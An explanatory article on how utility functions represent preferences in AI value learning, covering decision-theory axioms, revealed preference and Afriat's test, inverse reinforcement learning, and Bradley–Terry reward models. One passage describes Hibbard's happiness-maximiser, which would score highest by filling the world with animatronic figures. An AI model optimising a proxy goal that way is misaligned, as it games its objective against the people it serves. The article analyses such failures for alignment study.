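# Utility functions as representations of preferences over outcomes in AI value learning

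## Outcomes, preferences and utility functions

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to describe choice. AI researchers have adopted them for value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence so that it can act on those values. Several of the field's main methods depend on them, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that both methods assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

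Much of what a person values never shows in their behaviour. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a scorpion in his bedroom. He values not having one there, but he has never had the chance to show it, say by running away from one. A system that runs his house should still keep scorpions out, so it needs to represent this value without any past behaviour towards scorpions to infer it from. The same is true for technologies that nobody has built yet and catastrophes that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of filling such gaps the value generalization problem.

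### Outcomes and preferences

An outcome is a way things could turn out. It can be a complete possible world or a set of worlds that share some feature. In de Font-Reaulx's example, the outcome in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome is the set of all worlds where it stands there, however else they differ. For calculation, decision theorists usually require that the outcomes not overlap and that together they cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them occurs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk needs only three outcomes: dry with free hands, dry but carrying an umbrella, and wet.

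People divide up possibilities like this easily, but it is harder for a machine. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), an early technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system trained to produce diamond. Its programmers label each training outcome by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later develops a better physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms in its new model of the world, and so rate nearly all outcomes alike. A utility function is therefore only as good as the match between its outcomes and what people had in mind when they supplied the labels.

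A preference compares two outcomes. Decision theory usually starts from weak preference, in which a person finds outcome A at least as good as outcome B. If they also find B at least as good as A, they are indifferent between the two; otherwise, they strictly prefer A.

Comparisons like these form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. This excludes the answer "I can't compare them", which is different from "I like them equally". Transitivity means that if the person finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, they also find C at least as good as A.

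The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. They start with A, swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to exchange C for A. They end up with A again but have less money, even though every trade agreed with their preferences. The argument concerns what a rational person would do, and real people sometimes violate both assumptions.

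### From a ranking to numbers

A function u represents a person's preferences if u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when the person finds A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the basic result that, for a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. When they are, one such function assigns each outcome the number of outcomes, itself included, that the person finds no better than it. Someone who ranks a sea holiday above a city holiday, and a city holiday above staying at home, gets 3 for the sea, 2 for the city and 1 for home. Conversely, preferences that match a set of numbers must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive.

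Infinite sets need a further condition. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that complete and transitive preferences over bundles of goods, in any quantities, have a utility function if they are also continuous. Continuity means that if a sequence of outcomes approaches a limit and every outcome in the sequence is at least as good as B, then the limit is also at least as good as B. The same must also hold with "no better than" in place of "at least as good as".

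Suppose someone compares lives by years of health and uses money only to break ties. This person can rank any two lives, but no utility function can represent the ranking. For each amount of health, a life with £1,000 must get a higher number than a life with no money, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different amounts of health cannot overlap, because more health always ranks higher. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each amount of health would need its own fraction. But there are only as many fractions as counting numbers, and a continuous scale of health has more points than that.

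The functions in these results are ordinal, meaning that only the order of their values matters. The three holidays, scored 3, 2 and 1, could equally be scored 1,000, 2 and 1. Mohs' scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc, but the seven-point difference does not measure how much harder topaz is.

### Lotteries and strength of preference

A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between actions whose results are certain. But most actions have uncertain results, so it also matters how much better one outcome is than another. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found that this can be inferred from a person's attitudes to risk.

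Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Certain outcomes count as lotteries with a single prize, and a lottery may have other lotteries as prizes. The theorem has four axioms:

1. Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries or call them equal.
2. Transitivity: the ranking of lotteries contains no cycles of the kind a money pump exploits.
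3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if the person finds B at least as good as A, they still do when the same chance of the same third outcome C dilutes both.

Continuity in this list is about probabilities. It implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking, which many people resist at first. Most people would deny that they would risk death for $10, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory notes, they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

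Given a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By Continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. By Independence, a person is indifferent between any lottery and the same lottery with each prize replaced by its matching gamble. After these replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the overall chance of the best is the weighted average above, which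 is the lottery's expected utility. A person who meets the axioms prefers the lottery with the greater chance of the best outcome, and so prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

None of this requires anyone to calculate the sum. The theorem establishes that the function exists for a person whose preferences fit the axioms, but it does not specify how that person thinks when choosing.

If the person with the three holidays is indifferent between the city and a lottery with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of staying at home, then a utility function that assigns 1 to the sea and 0 to home must assign 0.7 to the city. The table shows this function beside two others that rank the holidays in the same order. Each lottery's figure is the average of its prizes' figures, weighted by their probabilities.

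| Option | u | 10u + 5 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea holiday | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| City holiday | 0.7 | 12 | 0.49 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 70/30 lottery over sea and home | 0.7 | 12 | 0.7 |
| 50/50 lottery over sea and home | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each utility by 10 and adding 5 changes the numbers but not the choices. The city still ties with the 70/30 lottery, at 12 each, and still beats the 50/50 lottery, by 12 to 10. This holds for any lottery, because the weighted average of 10u + 5 is ten times the weighted average of u, plus 5. Squaring the utilities still ranks the sea first and home last, but it can change choices between lotteries. The city now scores 0.49 and the 50/50 lottery 0.5, so a system that maximised expected u² would choose the lottery even though the person prefers the city.

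A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is cardinal, meaning that the relative sizes of the differences between its values are meaningful, as well as their order. It is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any constant b and any a greater than 0.

That freedom creates a problem for a system that serves more than one person. Two people can share the ranking and the 70/30 indifference, and so have identical utility functions, even though one would love the sea holiday and the other would merely find it the least bad option. Their preferences over holidays and lotteries don't reveal this difference. Likewise, the zero at "home" only marks the bottom of the scale and doesn't mean that staying at home is worthless.

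Few real choices come with stated odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to people who have to supply their own probabilities. In his framework, an act links each state of the world, such as rain or no rain, to an outcome. If a person's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities, which represent the person's beliefs, and a utility function that is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Richard Jeffrey later developed an alternative that assigns values to propositions in general.

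Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem likewise requires preferences over every mixture of every lottery. A system that observes someone's life sees only a tiny part of these preferences. The theorems guarantee that the complete preferences determine a nearly unique utility function, but not that the available evidence does.

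### Value learning, narrow and ambitious

Soares argues that programmers can't write down the right utility function, so it has to be inferred. His example is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then building a more intelligent one to bring about as much of it as possible. A world full of easily made animatronic figures that mimic happiness would score highest on that goal. The goal counts happy-looking things but doesn't specify their size or moral worth, so an optimiser could change either without lowering its score. Hibbard has since acknowledged this flaw.

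Soares borrows his alternative from image recognition. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but engineers can train a system to do it with labelled examples. A value learner would be trained in a similar way to rate outcomes. It would have a model of the world and a rating for each outcome it could bring about, with the ratings serving as a utility function. Labelled data would adjust the ratings, and the system would take whichever action led to the best-rated outcome.

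Training does not solve the problem with the animatronics. If the data contain happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the simplest pattern that fits may still be that human-shaped things professing happiness are good, because nobody thought to include a fake with a low rating. Soares would like a learner to notice which features its data barely cover and ask its operators about them. This is also difficult, because such a system might ask many questions about wind patterns long before it asks whether the happy-looking things need brains. The label for the animatronic figure and the evidence about the scorpion are both missing because they seemed too obvious to mention.

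How much the gaps matter depends on what the system is for. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ends of a spectrum. A narrow learner learns the subgoals a person is currently pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment. An ambitious learner learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing their goals after their death. Over months and years, it might also choose quite different subgoals from theirs if those served what they really want.

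The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning a utility function that captures "what humans care about". A system that optimised this function more capably than people do could make the world better for them than they could themselves, whereas imitation can at best match the person imitated. As an idealisation, the essay assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including people's reactions in simulated surroundings with false memories of their lives so far. These assumptions set aside practical problems, such as a system acting on its estimate of the function while that estimate is still poor, and leave the question of whether any amount of human behaviour would be enough to define the right function.

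A playlist generator needs information only about how someone values music, so the scorpion example is irrelevant to it. De Font-Reaulx generalizes from this that the more outcomes a system can influence, the more of them its record of a person's values must cover accurately. A system far more capable than people would need an accurate record even for far-fetched catastrophes, for which there is the least evidence.

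### Reward, expected return and total value

Many value-learning methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its vocabulary overlaps confusingly with that of decision theory. A reward function scores states or actions directly, without counting what they lead to. The expected return of a state is the total reward the system can expect from that state onwards. Textbooks call this the value of the state, but "expected return" is clearer when people's values are also under discussion.

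*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies games played over several rounds with a partner. Its utility function assigns a value to each possible outcome of the game, while a separate action-value function gives the expected utility of making a certain move now and playing optimally afterwards. A player who comes to expect different behaviour from the partner will evaluate the same move differently even if the player's preferences stay the same, so a change in behaviour does not always indicate a change in preferences.

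An outcome's total value to someone combines its intrinsic value, which it has for its own sake, with its instrumental value, which comes from what the person expects it to bring about. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu.

An example with invented numbers shows how reward, expected return and total value differ. Suppose having the flu has a reward of −10 and everything else, including the vaccination, has a reward of 0. Miriam believes that her risk of flu is 50% without the vaccine and 10% with it. Her expected return is then −1 if she is vaccinated and −5 if she isn't. The total value of being vaccinated is the difference between these two returns, which is 4.

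Now suppose that an earlier infection had already reduced her risk to 10%, whether or not she is vaccinated. The expected return of being vaccinated is still −1, because it depends only on future outcomes, but the total value drops to 0. A system that wrongly treated the 4 as a reward would have a reason to vaccinate her again.

### What the numbers stand for and how far they reach

De Font-Reaulx represents a value as a pair (o, v), where o is an outcome and v is a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. The pairs for every outcome the person cares about make up a value function, V(o). A scorpion in the bedroom has a low number in V, even for someone who has never thought about scorpions. De Font-Reaulx treats V as a cardinal utility function, so the sign of v is meaningful only relative to a fixed baseline, such as the same bedroom without a scorpion.

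The AI system forms its own version, V′, from the part of V that the person manages to communicate, which de Font-Reaulx labels S. Even if V′ matches V perfectly on S, it may differ from V elsewhere. Two candidates for V′ could assign the same values to tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise, while one assigns −50 to the scorpion and the other assigns +50.

Researchers can accept every theorem above and still disagree about what such a function is, because the theorems don't settle what its numbers represent or how widely those numbers apply.

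Utility numbers can be read as a summary of a person's choices. Economists who hold the theory of revealed preference take preferences to be choices, or dispositions to choose. Completeness then holds almost automatically, because a person facing two options has to end up with one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. A person may have no judgement about how two options compare, or may make a choice that fails to express the judgement they have. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill had earlier understood utility as pleasure or happiness, and the philosopher John Broome has interpreted it as a measure of what is objectively better. The same numbers could appear under any of these readings, so the reading determines whether a system that acts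 on them would be serving a person's habits or their good.

It is equally unclear which outcomes the function covers. A representation theorem starts from preferences over a given set of outcomes and assigns numbers to those outcomes. De Font-Reaulx's V extends to anything the person would judge on encountering it, which presupposes that there is a fact about how they would judge it. That is hard to doubt for a scorpion, but much less clear for a technology that would change the person's life and outlook before they judged it, since their judgment might depend on how they first encountered it or whose arguments they heard first.

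## The view that a utility function summarises choices

In revealed preference theory, a utility function is a compact description of what someone chooses. The economist Paul Samuelson started the theory in 1938. Most economists at the time thought nobody could measure utility, which made it a poor basis for a science. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone.

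If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the basket bought. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, no later purchase should reveal the opposite preference. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to rule out longer cycles, such as purchases that reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. As Beck notes, this made the theory equivalent to the utility theory it was meant to replace. The theory had become a way of constructing utility functions.

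The view is attractive mainly because anyone can observe choices, whereas feelings are private. It also avoids any claim about how people decide. Samuelson, in his 1970 Nobel lecture, compared economics with physics, where a ball rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain integral. The ball has no aims, but the description helps physicists predict how it will move. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies the same method to an adversary's radar. A drone's manoeuvres replace prices, and the radar's responses replace purchases. Without assuming that the radar has a mind, an observer can then test whether it is maximising some utility function, estimate the function and predict what the radar will do next.

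The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this approach in their 2005 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They were criticising neuroeconomics, which uses brain measurements to test and revise economic theories. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they accept psychology as an inspiration for models and accept experiments that challenge a model's assumptions about behaviour. They reject using brain data to refute a model that contains no claims about brains. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), agreed that a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but thought that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to winning the argument by definition.

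*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) offers a more modest defence. Thoma concedes that economists need some information about people's beliefs to describe their options, but she still takes preferences to be patterns in choice. By leaving motives unspecified, economists can apply one theory to agents who decide in very different ways, and the theory survives if a particular account of human psychology turns out to be wrong. Beck replies that a theory could treat preferences as mental states and keep these advantages, so long as it defines preferences by what they do and not by how a brain produces them.

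Beck also raises an older objection that if a preference for vegetarian food is just a pattern of choosing it, the preference can't cause someone to order the falafel. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that a theory can explain choices by bringing many of them under one pattern, without citing their causes. That may be enough for an economist who wants to predict demand, but it is less helpful to an AI system that has to decide whether someone's habit is worth serving.

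### Testing choices for consistency

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an observer knows what a person would buy at every combination of prices and income. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, credit Sydney Afriat with extending the theory to realistic data. In 1967 Afriat showed how to test a finite list of purchases.

Suppose rice costs £1 a kilo on Monday and beans cost £2, and the prices swap on Tuesday. The table shows what two baskets cost on each day and what two shoppers buy.

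| Day | 1 kg rice, 2 kg beans | 2 kg rice, 1 kg beans | Ann buys | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £5 | £4 | 1 kg rice, 2 kg beans | 2 kg rice, 1 kg beans |
| Tuesday | £4 | £5 | 2 kg rice, 1 kg beans | 1 kg rice, 2 kg beans |

On Monday Ann pays £5 for a basket with more beans, though a basket with more rice costs £4. She could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the remaining pound on a little more of both foods. If she prefers more food to less, the basket with more beans must have the higher utility. On Tuesday the prices are swapped and she pays £5 for the basket with more rice, so by the same reasoning it must have the higher utility. Both can't be true, so no utility function that rises with the amounts of food fits Ann's purchases.

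Afriat's theorem generalises this test. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a list of purchases fits some increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of revealed preferences with at least one strict link. A link is strict when the rejected basket was cheaper than the one bought.

Ben passes. On each day he buys the £4 basket when the other would have cost him £5, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two. Afriat's method also produces a function that fits, such as one that scores each basket by the lower of its Monday cost and its Tuesday cost. Both of his baskets score 4, and anything else he could have bought for £4 on either day scores at most 4, because it cost no more than £4 that day. The function reproduces his purchases even though Ben has surely never thought about food in this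 way.

Many other functions also fit the same purchases. Some rank the basket with more rice above the one with more beans, and others do the opposite. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that any list of purchases that passes the test fits a function that is continuous and concave, which means roughly that the value of a mix of two baskets is never lower than the average of their values. Fitting such a function therefore doesn't show that the shopper's tastes are continuous or concave, because no finite list of purchases could have shown otherwise.

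People can fail the test by a little or a lot, and Afriat later proposed measuring this by how much of their budget they would have to be wasting for their choices to make sense. Ann spends £5 where £4 would have bought the alternative, so she passes if the test tolerates a waste of 20%. Passing means very little if prices never change and a shopper's spending only grows, because each new basket was too expensive on all the earlier occasions, so no pattern of purchases could fail.

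### The objection that any behaviour fits

Critics of the view object that any behaviour maximises some function. The simplest example is a constant function, which gives every option the same number, so whatever a person picks is among the best. Dziewulski and colleagues acknowledge that a constant function fits every possible set of purchases. Another function assigns 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. Either function would fit Ann's choices, or those of someone who shops by tossing coins.

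The usual reply is to restrict what the function may depend on. Camerer (2004), in *How can neuroscience inform economics*, explains that economists avoid circularity by assuming that choices are consistent, so someone who has revealed a preference for A over B should not later choose B over A. This assumption rules anything out only if A and B are the same options on both occasions. In Afriat's test, utility depends only on the quantities in the basket and must increase with them. This excludes constant functions, and two purchases were then enough to refute the hypothesis that Ann was maximising utility.

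But the restriction is an assumption about Ann. On both days she bought more of whichever food was more expensive, so perhaps she treats a high price as a sign of quality. If utility can also depend on price, her purchases are consistent after all. Thoma, whom Beck quotes, says that a description of the options should include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it was present. She gives the example of someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to keep calm. The labels "coffee" and "tea" are too coarse to describe these choices, so the description should mention the meeting, as in "tea before an important meeting".

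If this rule had no limit, it would bring the triviality back, because an observer could explain away any inconsistency by finding some difference between the two occasions. The limit is that a good description applies more than once. "Ann buys more of the pricier food" lets the observer predict what she will buy on Wednesday. A function that needs a new feature for every purchase can't predict anything, and it is as long as the list of purchases, so it fails even as a summary.

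Beck thinks Thoma's rule for describing options depends on motives more than she admits. The features that would change a person's choice are the ones their motives respond to, so an observer who uses the rule relies on information about motives, which the theory was supposed not to need.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The same approach entered machine learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The usual task is to find behaviour that earns a high return. Ng and Russell instead started with behaviour they assumed to be optimal and looked for the reward functions that would make it so. They wanted a reward function and not just a copy of the behaviour because, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a reward function describes a task more succinctly and transfers better to new settings.

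Their method compares the expected return of each action the agent takes with the expected return of the alternatives. Suppose a commuter could walk straight to the office, but always goes through a park, which takes one step longer. Let a reward count for 0.9 of its value if it comes one step from now and 0.81 if it comes two steps from now, and ignore whatever happens after the commuter arrives. The two routes have these returns:

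Direct: 0.9 × r(office)

Through the park: 0.9 × r(park) + 0.81 × r(office)

If the commuter's route is optimal, the second return is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to r(park) ≥ 0.1 × r(office). Rewards of 2 for the park and 10 for the office satisfy this inequality. So do rewards of 0 and −5, which describe someone who dreads work and is putting it off. The constant function that sets both rewards to 0 also satisfies it.

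Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To choose among the candidates, they suggested a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes reward functions that are zero everywhere, but it is a rule of thumb rather than something learned from the agent. Later proofs show how little behaviour alone can determine. Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for cases where the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, and a third for cases where the observer has seen only a limited number of the agent's paths.

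Krishnamurthy points out that classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes the agent is optimal without testing this. Afriat's test first checks whether the choices fit any utility function of the permitted kind, and only then estimates one.

Researchers in the new field also stopped treating the function as only a summary. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already mentions finding the reward function that a natural system is optimising, as though the system had one. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot play a game in which both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at first. The robot's uncertainty only makes sense if one function really is the human's. If the function were only a summary of choices, two functions that fit every choice would be equally correct, and there would be nothing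 further to find out.

### Fitting imperfect choices

People don't always choose what they like best, and a model that assumes they do will break on the first slip. Most value-learning systems therefore use Boltzmann choice, in which better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen. When the results of each option are certain, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β × u(c)) / [sum of exp(β × u) over all the options]

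The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 they choose uniformly at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. If two options have utilities 2 and 1, a person with β = 1 chooses the better one with probability e² / (e² + e), or about 73%. At β = 5 the probability is more than 99%.

If the utilities double to 4 and 2 and the reliability halves to 0.5, every product β × u stays the same, so the rate is still 73%. No number of choices of this kind could distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

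For choices between two options, the Boltzmann formula is the same as a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting each item's strength to exp(β × u) gives the Boltzmann formula.

Reward models for language models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a score, and training adjusts it to make the labellers' verdicts as probable as possible. Developers normally fix the reliability at 1. If labellers then prefer answer A to answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. Only the gap matters,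 since adding the same amount to both scores changes no probability.

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern approach, the size of the gap between two utilities comes from the gambles a person would accept. Here it comes from how often people choose one option over the other, which can be a poor guide to how much they care. Someone offered £10 or £9 will take the £10 every time. The model can match a rate of 100% only by making the gap as large as possible, even though the person would hardly mind getting £9.

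Allowing for mistakes also weakens the test of consistency. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, observe that once economists add statistical errors to a model, it can accommodate any set of observations. Ann's two purchases would no longer rule out a utility function, because one of them might be a mistake. The Boltzmann model still makes testable predictions about how often people choose each option. If a person with a reliability of 1 chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the difference in utility is about 1 for each pair. The difference between A and C is then about 2, so they should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If the real figure over many trials is 60%, no set of utilities fits.

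It is also doubtful that labellers' verdicts are choices in Samuelson's sense. A shopper pays for a basket and takes it home, whereas a labeller only states which of two answers is better and receives neither. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists the use of such stated preferences as an extension of the Boltzmann model, which was originally a model of action. Lambert adds in *The Nature of Preferences* that labellers' standards can drift over a long series of examples, while training treats each verdict as independent.

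### Outcomes that were never on offer

A summary of past choices can still have implications for new ones. Suppose that rice and beans both cost £1 a kilo on Wednesday and that Ben, the consistent shopper, spends £3. If he stays consistent, he will buy between 1 and 2 kilos of each. Buying 2.5 kilos of rice and half a kilo of beans, for example, would be inconsistent. That basket would have cost £3.50 at Monday's prices, but he spent £4 on 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, which revealed a strict preference for Monday's basket. He can buy Monday's basket again on Wednesday for exactly £3. The same reasoning excludes every basket with more than 2 kilos of rice, and Tuesday's purchase excludes every basket with less than 1.

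Forecasts of this kind need no formula for the consumer's tastes. Crawford and De Rock warn that the bounds can be very wide with few observations, but they narrow as purchases accumulate. In *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, Blundell (2005) reports tight bounds on how consumers respond to changes in prices and taxes, and finds that they work well in practice.

These bounds all concern new quantities of goods that people already buy. Ben's grocery purchases don't limit how he might rank having a scorpion in his bedroom. Economists often assume a formula for utility, estimate its parameters from observed choices and apply it to options that nobody has observed. A reward model does something similar when it scores an answer unlike any in its training data. Both methods always produce a number, but the less the new option resembles the old ones, the more that number depends on the formula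 or the network and the less it depends on the person's choices.

Defenders of the view have good reason to appeal to what a person would choose, because definitions based only on actual choices go wrong for new options. If preferring A to B means having chosen A over B, then someone who has never faced that choice has no preference between them. If it means never having chosen B when A was available, the same person prefers A to B and also B to A.

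It is doubtful that a hypothetical choice counts as an observation, because nobody has observed it. A claim about it is a prediction, which can still be justified. Chemists can call a sugar cube soluble before anyone has put it in water because they have dissolved many other cubes made of the same material. A prediction about how a person will choose when they first encounter something needs similar support, either from the choices of similar people or from a theory of what drives the person's choices.

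It also has to specify what the person would believe at the time. Beck borrows an example from Thoma in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. Recording this as a preference for wasabi would lead to bad predictions about Sam's next meal. A choice between a bedroom with a scorpion and one without doesn't reveal a preference about scorpions if the person doesn't know the scorpion is there. Thoma accepts this, so she lets the description of the options include beliefs. The view therefore needs some information about minds, though it still makes no claims about motives.

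People can care about outcomes that no individual gets to choose. A voter chooses only how to vote, but may care a great deal about who becomes president. The economist Burkhard Schipper argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* (2009) that standard economics itself has content that no choice procedure could reveal. Defenders of the view can imagine a choice in which the voter alone picks the winner, but the voter will never face that choice, and having such power might itself affect what the voter chooses.

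Beck uses Thoma's coffee drinker to show how much changes when a utility function has to cover hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. Suppose an observer has seen her choose only on days without an important meeting. A function that always ranks coffee above tea summarises those choices perfectly, and so does one that reverses the ranking before a meeting. At most one of them is right about what she would do before a meeting, and the observer can't tell which from the choices so far. She could tell the observer that she switches to tea when she needs to stay calm, but that would be evidence about her reasons, not a choice between coffee and tea.

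## The view that a utility function records valuations behind behaviour

The coffee drinker's remark about staying calm isn't a choice, so it has no clear place in revealed preference theory. Mentalists can use it as evidence, because they hold that preferences are states of mind and that whatever a person chooses, says or regrets is evidence of those states. De Font-Reaulx applies this to values, which he takes to be psychological facts. On this view, a utility function can fit everything a person has ever done and still misrepresent their values, because false beliefs, habits and slips also affect what people do.

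### Choices depend on beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defines a preference as a person's ranking of alternatives in light of everything they consider relevant to the choice, including their moral commitments. Preferences in this sense cause choices only in combination with beliefs, so a false belief can lead someone to choose what they don't prefer, as when Sam ate a spoonful of wasabi. Similarly, a diner who would rather have the fish may order the soup because they wrongly think the fish has run out. Hausman had argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. In his view, its defenders had turned a reasonable demand for testable theories into a ban on mentioning anything unobservable.

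An observer who knows about someone's false belief can sometimes learn more from their choices than one who ignores it. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of someone who has just seen a coin land heads six times. He chooses to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the reverse. If he believes the gambler's fallacy, that a run of one side makes the other more likely, then he is choosing blueberries for the outcome he thinks more likely, so he must prefer them. An observer who attributed his choices to a taste for betting on change would learn nothing about which berries he prefers.

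The economist Amartya Sen (1993) goes further in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that nobody can tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss Sen's example of a guest at a dinner party. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices, because the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. But both times the guest is politely leaving the largest apple for someone else.

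As with the coffee and tea, an observer could make the choices consistent by redescribing the options, for example as "taking the largest apple left". Several explanations would still fit. The guest may follow a rule of politeness for its own sake, or may want the host's approval. These motives would lead to different behaviour if the host left the room, and the guest could also say which one they had. Dietrich and List conclude that one explanation can be right even when the choices so far don't show which.

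Sen thought economists used "preferred" mainly for what a person chooses or for what makes the person better off. Hausman disagrees and rejects both meanings. Someone can prefer that a particular party control the Senate while rightly believing that this won't affect her interests. An AI system that served her preferences in Hausman's sense would therefore sometimes do things that didn't benefit her, because she cared about something other than herself.

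### The argument that preferences are real

Gul and Pesendorfer, who defended "mindless economics", wanted economists to test their theories only against choices and to treat two theories as equivalent if they predict the same choices. Dietrich and List think this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Even if choices were the only evidence economists had, a theory that explained those choices could still be about states of mind.

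Their positive argument starts from scientific practice. Scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that whatever their best theories require is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists believe in electrons for this reason, although they detect them only indirectly, for example by trails in a cloud chamber. The best theories of economic decisions require functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should treat preferences and beliefs as real too.

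One might object that a utility function can be part of a good theory of something without a mind, such as the radar in Krishnamurthy's work. Dietrich and List rely on a version of functionalism, which defines a state of mind by the role it plays. A preference is a state that motivates action, and a belief is one that represents how things are. They must therefore either credit the radar with simple preferences or find a reason to treat it differently. The obvious reason is that engineers can explain the radar without mentioning preferences. If neuroscientists could do the same for people, their argument would be much weaker.

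Dietrich and List accept that the dispute is mostly metaphysical in one special case. If an observer knows what someone would choose from every set of options, and the choices are perfectly consistent, then exactly one ranking fits them. The ranking then adds no information beyond the choices, but no value learner ever has this much evidence.

### Slips, wanting and liking

Some people act against their preferences even when they have no false beliefs. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and the other with two. The child knows that they will get the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats anyway, and so get only two.

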